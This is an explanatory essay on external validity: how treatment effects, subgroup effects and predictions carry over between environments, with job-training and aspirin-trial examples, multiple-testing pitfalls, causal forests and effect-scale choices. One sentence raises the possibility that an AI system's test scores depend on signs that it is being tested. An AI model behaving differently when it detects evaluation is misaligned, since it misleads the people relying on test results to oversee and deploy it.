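# When findings about subgroups and AI systems carry over to a new environment, and when to defer

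## Treatment effects, subgroups and environments

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds outside the setting where it was obtained. It matters whenever people use evidence from one setting to make decisions in another, as when a health service adopts a drug tested abroad or a firm deploys an AI system because of its test scores. Job training is a well-documented example.

In the 1980s the Center for Employment Training (CET), a community organisation in San Jose, California, took part in two large multi-site experiments, one with young high-school dropouts and one with single mothers from minority groups. It was the only site in either experiment with large gains in employment and earnings, according to *The Challenge of Repeating Success in a Changing World* (Miller, Bos and colleagues, 2005). According to the U.S. Department of Labor's (2006) summary of the same report,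 the department began helping other organisations copy the programme in 1992, and between 1995 and 1999 twelve sites used a lottery to decide which of over 1,400 young people would get access to it. The department wanted to know whether other organisations could run the programme and whether it would work as well elsewhere.

CET's success in San Jose mostly did not carry over to the sites that copied it. Only four of the twelve sites implemented all the key parts of the model, and even there access to CET did not raise employment or earnings over four and a half years. Miller and colleagues do not think this refutes the San Jose result, because so much else had changed. The earlier experiment took only young dropouts with low reading levels, while the copies also took high-school graduates. The economy was also strong, and other local programmes offered similar training, partly because of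 CET's earlier success. These changes affect results in different ways, which most of the definitions in this field exist to distinguish.

An environment, or site, is a setting with its own people or tasks, procedures and conditions. The source is the environment where the evidence comes from (San Jose), and the target is the environment where somebody wants to use it (each of the twelve sites).

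### Potential outcomes and subgroup effects

An applicant's potential outcomes are $Y(1)$, what she would earn in some later year with access to the programme, and $Y(0)$, what she would earn that year without it. The treatment effect for her is $Y(1)-Y(0)$, but nobody can observe both outcomes. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets access, so people with and without access have the same potential outcomes on average. Each group's mean earnings therefore estimate what the other group would have earned on average under the opposite assignment, and the difference between the two means estimates the average treatment effect, $E[Y(1)-Y(0)]$.

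$Y(0)$ is the outcome under whatever the applicant would have done without the programme, which by the late 1990s could well have been a similar course at a community college. At the four faithful sites, the employment rate in the control group, the people without access to the programme, reached 84 percent in the fourth year. So CET could have been as good as it was in San Jose, with $Y(1)$ unchanged, and still have had a smaller effect because $Y(0)$ had risen.

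A subgroup effect is the average treatment effect among units that share given characteristics $X$:

$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x].$$

Statisticians call the average effect within a subgroup the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. An effect modifier is a characteristic with which the size of the effect varies. At the four faithful CET sites, women with access were doing better than women in the control group after 30 months, while men with access were doing worse than men in the control group. Sex was an effect modifier while these differences lasted, but neither lasted beyond the third year. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of political scientists who run field experiments, warns that such a pattern may be caused by an unseen factor correlated with the modifier, rather than by the modifier itself. A planner who relies on the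 modifier in a new city is then assuming that the unseen factor is correlated with it there too.

A programme's average effect can change between environments even when its effect on each subgroup stays the same. Suppose a programme adds \$2,000 a year to the earnings of dropouts and nothing to those of graduates. The average effect is \$1,600 in a source city where 80 percent of trainees are dropouts, but \$600 in a target city where 30 percent are. If the programme added \$1,600 for everyone, the average would be the same in both cities. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) explains that the difficulty arises when both the effects differ across subgroups and the mix of effect modifiers differs between trial and target.

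Let $S=1$ mark people in the trial and $S=0$ people in the target who are outside the trial, as in *Estimating subgroup effects in generalizability and transportability analyses* (2021). The trial estimates $E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x, S=1]$. A planner needs the same expression with $S=0$, and a trial in the source provides no direct evidence on whether the two are equal.

### Internal and external validity

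According to Findley, Kikuta and Denly's *External Validity* (2021), the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity in 1957, influenced by Egon Brunswik's earlier work on representative design. The standard statement of the distinction is in Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment. External validity concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect extends. Campbell and Stanley thought that the question of external validity, like induction in general, can never be fully answered, and that the two kinds of validity often conflict because a feature that strengthens one may weaken the other.

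They also listed ways for external validity to fail:

- A test given before the treatment may make people more or less responsive to it.
- The kind of people who end up in the experiment may respond differently from others.
- People may react to the experimental arrangements themselves.
- When the same people receive several treatments, the earlier ones leave traces.

In 1979 Cook and Campbell made construct validity a separate category. It concerns whether a treatment or measurement matches the concept that researchers name it after. Campbell later suggested renaming external validity "proximal similarity", according to Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, but acknowledged that the new name probably wouldn't catch on. Although it didn't, the name describes well what people do in practice, which is to ask how closely a new place resembles the one in the study.

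Researchers disagree about which kind of validity comes first. For Campbell and Stanley, internal validity is the basic minimum, without which an experiment cannot be interpreted. Findley and colleagues question the point of worrying about causality without being able to discern external validity. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) object more precisely, in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, that a general causal claim has the form "α causes β in γ", where γ is a set of conditions, and that a claim that leaves γ unstated does not follow from the experiment, however well it was run. In their fictional example, a court in Riverside County, California, sends postcards that threaten absent jurors with fines, and turnout rises by 10 percent. An identical trial in richer Orange County shows no effect. Both trials are internally valid, but the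 fictional researchers' published claim, that enforcement messages cause juror turnout, was too broad from the start. Their new explanation, that affluence suppresses the effect, is a guess, because the two counties differ in many ways besides income.

Both camps seem to be partly right. Internal validity comes first, because an effect that was never real in the source can't carry over to a new environment. But a planner making a decision for Orange County needs more than a perfect trial in Riverside. The planner also needs reason to think the effect would carry over to Orange County.

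External validity covers two tasks, which Findley and colleagues call generalising, when the sample comes from the population of interest, and transport, when the target is a different population. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference*, give an example of transport in which someone reads that a preschool programme improved the reading of poor African American children in Memphis in the 1980s, and wonders whether a similar one would improve the mathematics of poor Hispanic children in Dallas. Random *selection* of participants from a national population would support generalising to that nation, but it does little for transport to a population elsewhere. Random *assignment* to treatment, the defining feature of a randomised trial, supports internal validity but neither generalising nor transport.

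Papers distinguish the two tasks slightly differently. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference* uses whether the trial participants are part of the target population, while *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (2024) uses whether the target population is limited to people who meet the trial's eligibility criteria or is broader. Under either definition, the problem in the harder cases is that the way the sample was formed does not guarantee that its members can represent people in the target population.

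Environments can also differ in more than their people. Findley and colleagues list six kinds of difference: mechanisms, settings, treatments, outcomes, units and time. The CET copies differed from the original San Jose programme in at least four of these. Their trainees were more employable, eight sites delivered a weaker version of the treatment, the local labour markets were stronger, and a decade had passed.

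### Covariate shift and conditional shift

A piece of elementary probability sorts most of these differences into two bins. Let $X$ be the characteristics that somebody has measured and $Y$ the outcome. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X).$$

$P(X)$ is the distribution of characteristics in a population, and $P(Y\mid X)$ is the distribution of outcomes among people with given characteristics. Under *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ differs between source and target while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) credits the term to Shimodaira (2000). Under *conditional shift*, $P(Y\mid X)$ differs, whether or not $P(X)$ does. For treatment effects, the pair of potential outcomes takes the place of $Y$.

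Conditional shift is closely related to what machine-learning researchers call "concept shift" or "concept drift". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines concept shift more narrowly, with $P(X)$ held fixed. The paper also describes prior probability shift, in which the joint distribution is factored as $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$ and only $P(Y)$ changes. For example, a disease ($Y$) may become more common while its symptoms ($X$) stay the same. By Bayes' rule, a patient with given symptoms is then more likely to have the disease, so this also counts as conditional shift.

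In the invented example, going from 80 percent dropouts to 30 percent was covariate shift, and the remedy was to average the source's subgroup effects again using the target's proportions. Suppose that a boom in the target city also cuts the effect among dropouts from \$2,000 to \$500. The true average there would be \$150, but reweighting would still give \$600. No one could detect the error from the source data or from the list of who lives in the target city.

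The same split applies to predictive models. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider a model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland to predict from demographic data whether a person has a job. Maryland may have more people from groups whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia. Refitting the model on reweighted West Virginia data may help with this covariate shift. People with the same demographics may instead have different chances of a job in the two states. Repairing this conditional shift may take new data from Maryland or new features.

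Cai and colleagues list several causes of conditional shift, including changes in measurement error, changes in behaviour, and changes in the distribution of unrecorded factors. For example, a difference in schooling between two cities is covariate shift if the trial recorded schooling, but appears as conditional shift if it didn't. So we can't say whether there is conditional shift between two places until we specify $X$, and measuring more variables can sometimes turn a conditional shift into a covariate shift that reweighting can handle.

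This approach is limited by site-level variables, which are conditions shared by everyone at a site, such as the local labour market or the way staff run a programme. Everyone who trained in San Jose in a given year faced the same labour market, so data from that site and year cannot show how the effect varies with labour markets. Adding the variable to $X$ does not help, because the target's value never occurs in the source. This violates the overlap condition, which requires every kind of unit in the target to also occur in the source.

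A programme can change its own site-level conditions. EGAP gives the hypothetical example of a skills course that moves a small group of workers into better jobs. If the course were offered to all workers, the supply of skilled jobs might run out, leaving many workers overqualified in their old jobs. This could happen even if they had the same measured characteristics as the small group.

### Three claims that people carry between environments

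The word "finding" covers claims of different kinds, and they need different things to stay put.

- **The effect of an intervention** carries over if units with the same measured characteristics have the same average difference between $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ in source and target.
- **The prediction of an outcome** carries over if units with the same values of the model's inputs have the same distribution of outcomes in source and target.
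- **The result of testing an AI system** carries over if the system, given the same kind of task, performs in use as it did under test.

An overall figure (such as an average effect, accuracy or test score) carries over to a new environment only if the mix of units or tasks also matches, or if analysts reweight for the difference.

These claims can fail separately. Suppose a boom raises everyone's earnings by \$3,000, trained or not. Every prediction of earnings is now \$3,000 too low, but the effect of training is unchanged. Or suppose a college opens nearby and offers equally good courses to anyone the programme turns away. A model that predicts the earnings of the programme's trainees stays accurate, but the programme's effect drops to roughly zero.

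An AI test result resembles a prediction, with the task as $X$ and the score as $Y$, except that the system's own behavior produces $Y$. $X$ must therefore also include whatever influences that behavior: the wording of the instructions, the tools available, the length of the job, and possibly signs that the system is being tested. A firm's gain from adopting the system is the effect of an intervention, which a test score does not estimate. For that effect, $Y(0)$ is how well the firm's staff would have done the work without the system.

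### Deferral

Someone who doubts that a claim will hold in the target does not have to choose between trusting it and ignoring it. Deferral means declining to act on a model's prediction and using something else instead. There are broadly three things to defer to:

- a default, which is whatever one would have done without the prediction, such as keeping the present programme;
- a human judge, such as a doctor or caseworker, who may know things about the case that the model's inputs leave out;
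- new evidence from the target, which might be a sample of local outcomes, a pilot or a full trial.

Deferral can apply to one case, as when a caseworker overrides a single recommendation, or to a whole environment. The *Project QUEST Evidence Summary* contains an example of the second. It rates a trial of a training programme for low-income adults as well-conducted, but because the participants were concentrated in San Antonio, Texas, it recommends a second trial in another setting to establish that the results generalise.

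All of these options, including the default, have drawbacks. Campbell and Stanley describe a school principal who must decide whether to replace a textbook with its revised edition. The principal can go wrong by adopting the new book when it is no better, or by keeping the old one when the new one is better. Either mistake can cost money, draw complaints from parents and teachers, and make instruction worse. Campbell and Stanley expect that a principal without research on the books' effect on instruction will give too much weight to money and complaints, and will keep the old book for another year.

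## When a difference between subgroups is real, and on which scale

Reweighting relies on accurate estimates of the subgroup effects. In the invented job-training example, it lowered the forecast from \$1,600 to \$600 for a city with fewer dropouts. If the true effect was \$1,600 for everyone and the gap between dropouts and graduates was due to chance, the reweighted forecast is \$1,000 too low, and a planner who ignored the subgroups would have made a better one. So there needs to be good evidence that a subgroup difference is real in the source before anyone relies on it in a target.

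### Chance findings

The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks at 417 hospitals, reported in *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (1988). Aspirin reduced vascular deaths over five weeks from 11.8 to 9.4 percent, a difference far too large to put down to chance in a trial of that size. But when the investigators divided the patients by star sign, the odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) were 9 percent higher with aspirin among those born under Gemini or Libra, and 28 percent lower among everyone else.

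Two medical subgroups in the same trial showed differences about as large as those between star signs, which nobody takes seriously. Aspirin had no apparent effect on deaths among diabetics or among patients with a previous heart attack. A doctor could easily invent an explanation for either result. But another trial had pointed the opposite way for diabetics, and in ISIS-2 aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks among patients with a previous one. Where there is little sign of real variation between subgroups, the ISIS-2 investigators recommend estimating the effect in an outlying subgroup by giving more weight to the overall result than to the subgroup's own data.

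Chance differences between subgroups also tend to change when the analysis changes. EBCTCG's *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"* gives an example from ISIS-1, an earlier heart-attack trial. Atenolol appeared to cut deaths on the first two days by 71 percent among Leos, against an average of 24 percent for the other star signs. For deaths over the first week, the only sign with a significant benefit was Scorpio.

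Such findings are common because researchers run many tests. If a treatment works equally well for everyone, each test for a difference at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of finding one. With nine independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^9$, or 37 percent. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of nine subgroup effects per trial across 379 cancer trials.

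### Testing the interaction

A common mistake is to test the treatment in each subgroup separately and compare whether the results are significant. EBCTCG illustrates this with a made-up trial. Among people with even birthdates, 18 of 500 treated patients and 22 of 500 controls die, which is not a significant difference. Among those with odd birthdates, 22 of 500 treated patients and 38 of 500 controls die, which is a significant difference. It would be wrong to conclude that the treatment works only for people born on odd dates. The reductions are 0.8 and 3.2 percentage points, and the 2.4-point gap between them has a standard error of about 1.9. According to EBCTCG, chance alone would produce a contrast at least this extreme about one time in eight.

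That gap between two subgroup effects is the *interaction*, and it is what needs testing. But an interaction test does not protect against searching for the most striking interaction. The Gemini and Libra result would pass one. In the published death counts, the gap is about three times its standard error (p near 0.002). (EBCTCG's table lists 564 aspirin deaths among the other ten signs, apparently a misprint for 654, since the total is 804.) However, there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, and nobody would have singled out this pair before seeing the results. Multiplying the p-value by 66, the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, raises it to roughly 0.13.

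How strict the correction should be depends on what the finding is for. Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, recommend limiting the probability of even one false positive when researchers want to confirm a claim. For exploration, they often prefer to limit the expected share of false positives among the findings, which is more lenient.

Researchers can also limit the number of tests by naming a few subgroups in advance. Smith (2022), in *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, suggests using theory to choose them. For example, an earnings subsidy should mainly bring into work people who were already close to taking a job. An evaluator could therefore plan to record whether applicants live with young children or sick relatives, since this affects how much they value time at home.

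### Why interactions need such large samples

Suppose that a trial has $N$ people, half of them treated, and that outcomes have standard deviation $\sigma$ in both arms. The estimated main effect is the difference between two means of $N/2$ people each, so its standard error is

$$SE_{\text{main}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

Now divide the trial into two equal subgroups, such as men and women, with half of each treated. Each subgroup is a trial of $N/2$ people, so the variance of its estimated effect is $4\sigma^2/(N/2)=8\sigma^2/N$. The two estimates are independent, so the variance of their difference is the sum:

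$$SE_{\text{interaction}}=\sqrt{\frac{8\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{8\sigma^2}{N}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

When two subgroups are the same size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many people. Detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many. If training adds \$1,250 for women and \$750 for men, the main effect is \$1,000 and the interaction is \$500. A trial that needs 1,000 people to detect the main effect would need 16,000 to detect the interaction.

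Most trials are only large enough to detect their main effect. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect has about a 29 percent chance of detecting an interaction of the same size, and an 11 percent chance of detecting one half that size. To reach significance, the estimate of the smaller interaction has to be at least 2.8 times its true value. So even a real subgroup difference that reaches significance will usually look smaller when measured again. A non-significant interaction is also weak evidence that the effect is the same for everyone.

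### Letting an algorithm find the subgroups

Using only a few planned subgroups wastes information when researchers have recorded dozens of characteristics. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, use the data to choose subgroups while keeping the statistics valid. They use a tree, which divides people by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 40 or finished school, until each person is in a final group, or leaf.

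A conventional tree uses the same data to choose the leaves and to estimate the average in each. This exaggerates the differences, because the algorithm looks for extreme values and puts them together. If it splits a group only when the observed gap exceeds some threshold, then the gaps that it finds will be larger, on average, than the true ones. Athey and Imbens call a tree *honest* if it uses separate data for the two jobs:

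1. Divide the sample at random into a training part and an estimation part.
2. In the training part, choose the splits that best separate large effects from small ones, allowing for the noisier estimates that small leaves will give. Since individual effects are unobservable, the algorithm scores splits by an estimate of the error rather than by the error itself.
3. Sort the people in the estimation part into the leaves, and in each leaf subtract the controls' mean outcome from that of the treated.

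The estimation part of the data played no role in choosing the leaves, so an ordinary confidence interval for each leaf's average effect is valid, as if someone had named the subgroups beforehand. However, splitting the data means each step has less of it. A valid interval for a leaf's average also doesn't show how accurate the tree is for particular kinds of people. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) establishes lower bounds on the error and concludes that standard trees need not be accurate across the whole range of characteristics.

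A causal forest, which Wager and Athey introduced in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2018), averages many honest trees. Each tree uses half of its own random subsample to choose splits and the other half to estimate effects. To estimate $\tau(x)$, the average effect for people with characteristics $x$, the forest finds the leaf they fall into in every tree and averages the effect estimates from those leaves. Wager and Athey also derived confidence intervals for $\tau(x)$ at a given $x$.

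Those intervals hold only when there are very few characteristics, according to Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*. Other methods face the same difficulty as forests. If $\tau$ has $p$ bounded derivatives and there are $d$ characteristics, no method can guarantee that its error shrinks faster than $N^{-p/(2p+d)}$. With $p=2$, halving the worst-case error takes about six times as much data when there is one characteristic and about a thousand times as much when there are 16.

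Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore ask for less. They give up on estimating $\tau(x)$ for each $x$, and test whether an algorithm's predictions pick up any real variation:

1. Split the data at random into an auxiliary sample and a main sample.
2. Train any machine-learning method on the auxiliary sample to predict each person's treatment effect. Call the prediction $S(x)$ and leave it fixed from here on. It may be biased or noisy.
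3. In the main sample, estimate the slope of the true effect on the prediction, $\beta=\mathrm{Cov}(\tau,S)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$. Random assignment makes this possible even though nobody observes $\tau$. If $S$ were exactly right, $\beta$ would be 1. If the effect does not vary, or $S$ misses the variation, $\beta$ is 0.
4. Sort the main sample into groups, such as fifths, by predicted effect, and estimate the average effect in each. Then compare the characteristics of the people who gained most and least.
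5. Repeat all of this for many random splits, and take the median estimate, p-value and confidence interval. To allow for the splitting, a test at the 5 percent level requires a median p-value below 2.5 percent.

The last step removes the temptation to keep redrawing a single split until the results look right. A $\beta$ clearly above zero is good evidence that effects vary, but a $\beta$ near zero is ambiguous because the algorithm may have missed real variation. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022), which offers alternative tests, warns that this can easily happen when there are many characteristics and the sample is small.

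A large sample doesn't guarantee success either. In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) tried 17 methods, including causal forests, on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with around 20,000 patients. No method was reliable on held-out patients from the same trial or on patients from the other trial. One measure was how often a model correctly ranked two matched pairs of patients by the treated member's apparent benefit, where guessing scores 0.5. In one of the trials, a method built on random forests scored 0.97 on the patients used to train it and 0.49 on the held-out patients. The causal forest's score fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

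Aspirin's effect may hardly vary with the characteristics that these trials recorded, which would explain why the methods failed to detect real differences. But most of them still produced widely varying predictions for individuals, and a doctor acting on these would have withheld aspirin from people whom it helps.

### How often subgroup claims hold up

Wallach and colleagues, in *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims*, examined 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of 64 trials. Only 46 of the claims were supported by a significant interaction test. Of those 46, the trial researchers had planned 13 in advance and corrected one for multiple testing. Researchers had tried to corroborate five of the 46 in later trials or meta-analyses. None of the five attempts found a significant difference, and every effect size from the meta-analyses was closer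 to zero than the original.

Zero out of five is weak evidence because the sample is so small. Even if 45 percent of such claims could be corroborated, five failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Some of the follow-up studies may also have been too small to detect an interaction. The stronger evidence is that few claims had proper support in the first place, and this doesn't seem to have improved much. Sherry and colleagues found 101 claims in cancer trials published from 2004 to 2020, and rated 94 of them as having low or very low credibility and none as having high credibility. Only one of the 379 trials corrected its subgroup analyses for multiple testing. Trials that had missed their main goal ran about two more subgroup tests on average, as one would expect if researchers were looking for a positive result to report.

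One of those claims came from the ARTIST trial, which compared chemotherapy with chemotherapy plus radiation after surgery for stomach cancer. The trial found no overall difference, but suggested that radiation might help patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. ARTIST 2 tested this directly in such patients and found no difference.

Pooling data from several trials gives a larger sample, but researchers can still search through subgroups until they find a difference. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* reviewed 356 protocols for such projects. Nearly all planned subgroup analyses, but only 4 percent stated which way the difference should go. Of the 166 published reports it could match to a protocol, 60 percent added unplanned analyses.

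*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more hopeful picture of models that combine several characteristics. It reviews 65 reports covering 162 trials. Researchers who modelled the treatment effect directly claimed to find variation in 31 cases, and Selby and colleagues judged 10 of these claims credible. Reanalyses sometimes contradicted each other: two teams applied causal forests to data from the same two blood-pressure trials, and only one found that the effect varied. But ten teams checked their models on an outside population or a non-random part of the trial, such as particular sites, and nine of these were among the credible claims. One of the nine models predicted that steroids for pneumonia would not benefit nearly half of the patients, those with lower levels of a blood marker of inflammation, and its predictions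 held in two further trials.

Nine out of ten is probably too optimistic, because teams whose checks fail have less reason to publish, and the reviewers gave successful checks a lot of weight when they scored credibility. Even so, a model that has correctly predicted effects in new patients has passed a kind of test that is never run on most published subgroup claims.

### The same effect on different scales

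Whether an effect varies between subgroups also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by a fifth. At a baseline risk (the risk without treatment) of 10 percent, it lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, and at 40 percent it lowers it by 8. The effect is constant when measured as a ratio but varies when measured as a difference. Both descriptions are correct, so one can say whether baseline risk is an effect modifier only after naming the scale. The exception is a treatment that helps one group and harms another, because it does so on every scale.

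For a decision about one patient, the absolute difference in risk usually matters more than the relative one. Selby and colleagues describe trials of prostate surgery in which the relative reduction in cancer deaths was about the same at every level of risk. For men in the lowest-risk quarter, the absolute reduction was roughly 0.2 percentage points over 15 years, which many might not consider worth an operation.

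The choice of scale changes the prediction when an effect is carried over to a new population. Suppose a drug trial finds a risk of 10 percent without the drug and 8 percent with it, and the new population's baseline risk is 40 percent. The table shows the prediction from holding each of four common measures constant. The survival ratio is the chance of surviving with the drug divided by the chance without it.

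| Measure held constant | Value in the trial | Predicted risk with the drug in the target | Percentage points saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | −2 points | 38% | 2 |
| Risk ratio | 0.80 | 32% | 8 |
| Odds ratio | 0.78 | 34.3% | 5.7 |
| Survival ratio | 1.02 | 38.7% | 1.3 |

The largest predicted benefit is six times the smallest, and the trial's overall result cannot show which is right.

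### Which measure carries over best

The risk difference is the simplest measure to average over subgroups, but it can give impossible answers. For example, subtracting 2 percentage points from a baseline risk of 1 percent gives a negative risk. The odds ratio never does this, and it treats death and survival symmetrically, but it does not average properly. Suppose a treatment lowers risk from 80 to 50 percent in one half of a population and from 50 to 20 percent in the other. The odds ratio is 0.25 in both halves, but in the whole population the risk falls from 65 to 35 percent, which is an odds ratio of 0.29. Because merging two groups can change the odds ratio even when it is the same in both, it is awkward to reweight.

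Huitfeldt and colleagues, in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), revive a proposal to use the risk ratio for treatments that prevent the outcome and the survival ratio for treatments that cause it. The biostatistician Mindel Sheps made the proposal under the same title in 1958. It is based on how treatments might work. Suppose a drug saves anyone with a certain gene, which a fifth of people have at every level of baseline risk. The drug then prevents a fifth of deaths everywhere, so the risk ratio is always 0.8. If instead a drug kills the 1 percent of people who are allergic to it, it kills 1 percent of those who would otherwise have survived, so the survival ratio is always 0.99.

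Colnet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion algebraically in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference... Which causal measure is easier to generalize?* (2023). Let $b$ be the baseline risk, $g$ the share of would-be deaths that the treatment prevents, and $h$ the share of would-be survivors whom it kills. The risk with treatment is

$$r = b - b\,g + (1-b)\,h.$$

If the treatment never kills ($h=0$), the risk ratio is $r/b=1-g$, which doesn't depend on the baseline risk $b$. If it never saves ($g=0$), the survival ratio is $(1-r)/(1-b)=1-h$, which doesn't depend on $b$ either. The risk difference depends on $b$ in both cases. An analyst who uses the right ratio can therefore ignore characteristics that change only the baseline risk and adjust only for those that change $g$ or $h$. For a continuous outcome such as earnings, the ordinary difference separates the effect from the baseline.

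The weak point of both arguments is that many treatments save some people and kill others. In ISIS-2, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase prevented many deaths, but seven patients who received it had confirmed bleeding in the brain, against none on placebo. A trial measures only two risks, with and without treatment, which are not enough to determine both $g$ and $h$. A fall from 10 to 8 percent fits $g=0.2$ with $h=0$ and $g=0.29$ with $h=0.01$ equally well. At a baseline risk of 40 percent, these pairs predict risks of 32 and 29 percent with treatment. At a baseline of 2 percent, they predict 1.6 and 2.4 percent, so under the second pair the drug does more harm than good.

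Cinelli and Pearl, in *Generalizing experimental results by leveraging knowledge of mechanisms* (2021), propose deriving the measure from the mechanism. In their example, Russian roulette kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have lived, whatever the usual causes of death in their city, so the survival ratio of 5/6 carries over from one city to another. This approach seems right in principle, because it makes people state the assumption on which the prediction depends. But few treatments have mechanisms that are understood this well, and $g$ and $h$ depend on both potential outcomes of the same person, which no trial reveals.

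Data can still provide evidence against a constant ratio. Selby and colleagues reviewed 23 analyses that reported effects varying with baseline risk. In 13, only the absolute effect varied, as a constant ratio would imply. In the other ten, the relative effect appeared to vary too. Some trials found no benefit among the patients at highest risk, possibly because their disease was already irreversible. In that case, $g$ falls as $b$ rises.

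For a mainly preventive treatment, the risk ratio applied to the target's baseline risk is a reasonable starting point. Estimating serious side effects separately is safer than using one ratio for both benefit and harm. The ISIS-2 investigators reasoned roughly this way about streptokinase. They expected 1 or 2 unnecessary deaths per thousand patients if doctors used it where it could do no good, and weighed that against a benefit that grows with the patient's risk of dying.

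## Conditions under which a subgroup effect carries over

A subgroup effect can be real in the source and still differ in the target. Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, give three assumptions under which a planner can forecast a programme's average effect at a new site before anyone runs it there. The forecast needs trial data from the source but only people's characteristics from the target.

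As before, $S=1$ marks people in the source, $S=0$ marks people in the target, and $X$ stands for the measured characteristics. $T$ is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for controls, and $Y$ is the observed outcome. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of".

1. *Random assignment:* in the source, chance decides who gets the treatment, so $T \perp (Y(0),Y(1)) \mid S=1$.
2. *Unconfounded location:* among people with the same measured characteristics, potential outcomes do not depend on the site, so $S \perp (Y(0),Y(1)) \mid X$.
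3. *Overlap:* people of every kind occur at both sites. For some $\delta>0$ and every $x$, $\delta < P(S=0\mid X=x) < 1-\delta$.

The third assumption is slightly stronger than necessary. Every kind of person in the target must occur in the source, but the source can also include kinds of people who don't occur in the target, because they get no weight in the forecast.

A lottery guarantees the first assumption. The second, unconfounded location, would be guaranteed only by a lottery that decided where people live, and choosing the source site at random would not be enough. People choose where to live, so a planner has to argue for unconfounded location from knowledge of the two places.

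Writing $Y(1)$ as a single number also assumes that the treatment comes in one version and that one person's outcome doesn't depend on who else is treated. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA.

### The lemma and its proof

Lemma 1 of Hotz and colleagues states that, under these assumptions,

$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid S=0]=E\big[\,E[Y\mid T=1,S=1,X]-E[Y\mid T=0,S=1,X]\;\big|\;S=0\,\big].$$

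The left side is the average effect in the target, which nobody has observed. The right side contains only outcomes from the source and characteristics from the target. The proof takes four steps:

1. The average effect in the target is the average of its subgroup effects, with each subgroup counted according to its share of the target: $E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid S=0]=E\big[E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X,S=0]\mid S=0\big]$. This is true of any population.
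2. By unconfounded location, each subgroup effect in the target equals the one in the source: $E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x,S=0]=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x,S=1]$. Overlap ensures that the source has a subgroup effect to use for every $x$ in the target.
3. Because of the lottery, treated people in a source subgroup have the same average $Y(1)$ as the whole subgroup, and controls have the same average $Y(0)$. The subgroup effect is therefore the difference between two observable means, $E[Y\mid T=1,S=1,X=x]-E[Y\mid T=0,S=1,X=x]$.
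4. Averaging these differences over the target's mix of characteristics gives the right side of the lemma.

### What goes wrong when an assumption fails

Suppose a course raises scores on a skills test by 10 points for young people and 2 points for old people. In a source where 70 percent of people are young, the average effect is $0.7\times10+0.3\times2=7.6$ points. In a target where 30 percent are young, it is $0.3\times10+0.7\times2=4.4$ points. When all three assumptions hold, the lemma gives exactly 4.4.

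Now suppose that assignment in the source was not random, and staff picked keen applicants who would have scored 4 points more than the others anyway. The subgroup effects then appear to be 14 and 6, and the forecast for the target is 8.4. This forecast is 4 points too high, because both subgroup effects are overstated by 4 points and the subgroup weights add up to one.

Unconfounded location fails if the sites differ in an effect modifier that nobody measured. Suppose the course adds 14 points for young people with a computer at home and 4 for those without one. In the source, 60 percent of young people have a computer, so the average effect among them is 10. In the target, only 10 percent do, so the average is 5. The true effect in the target is $0.3\times5+0.7\times2=2.9$, but the forecast is still 4.4 because it uses the source average of 10.

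The 1.5-point error is the product of three numbers: the 10 points that a computer adds to the effect, the 50-point gap in computer ownership (0.5), and the share of young people in the target (0.3). If any of them were zero, there would be no error.

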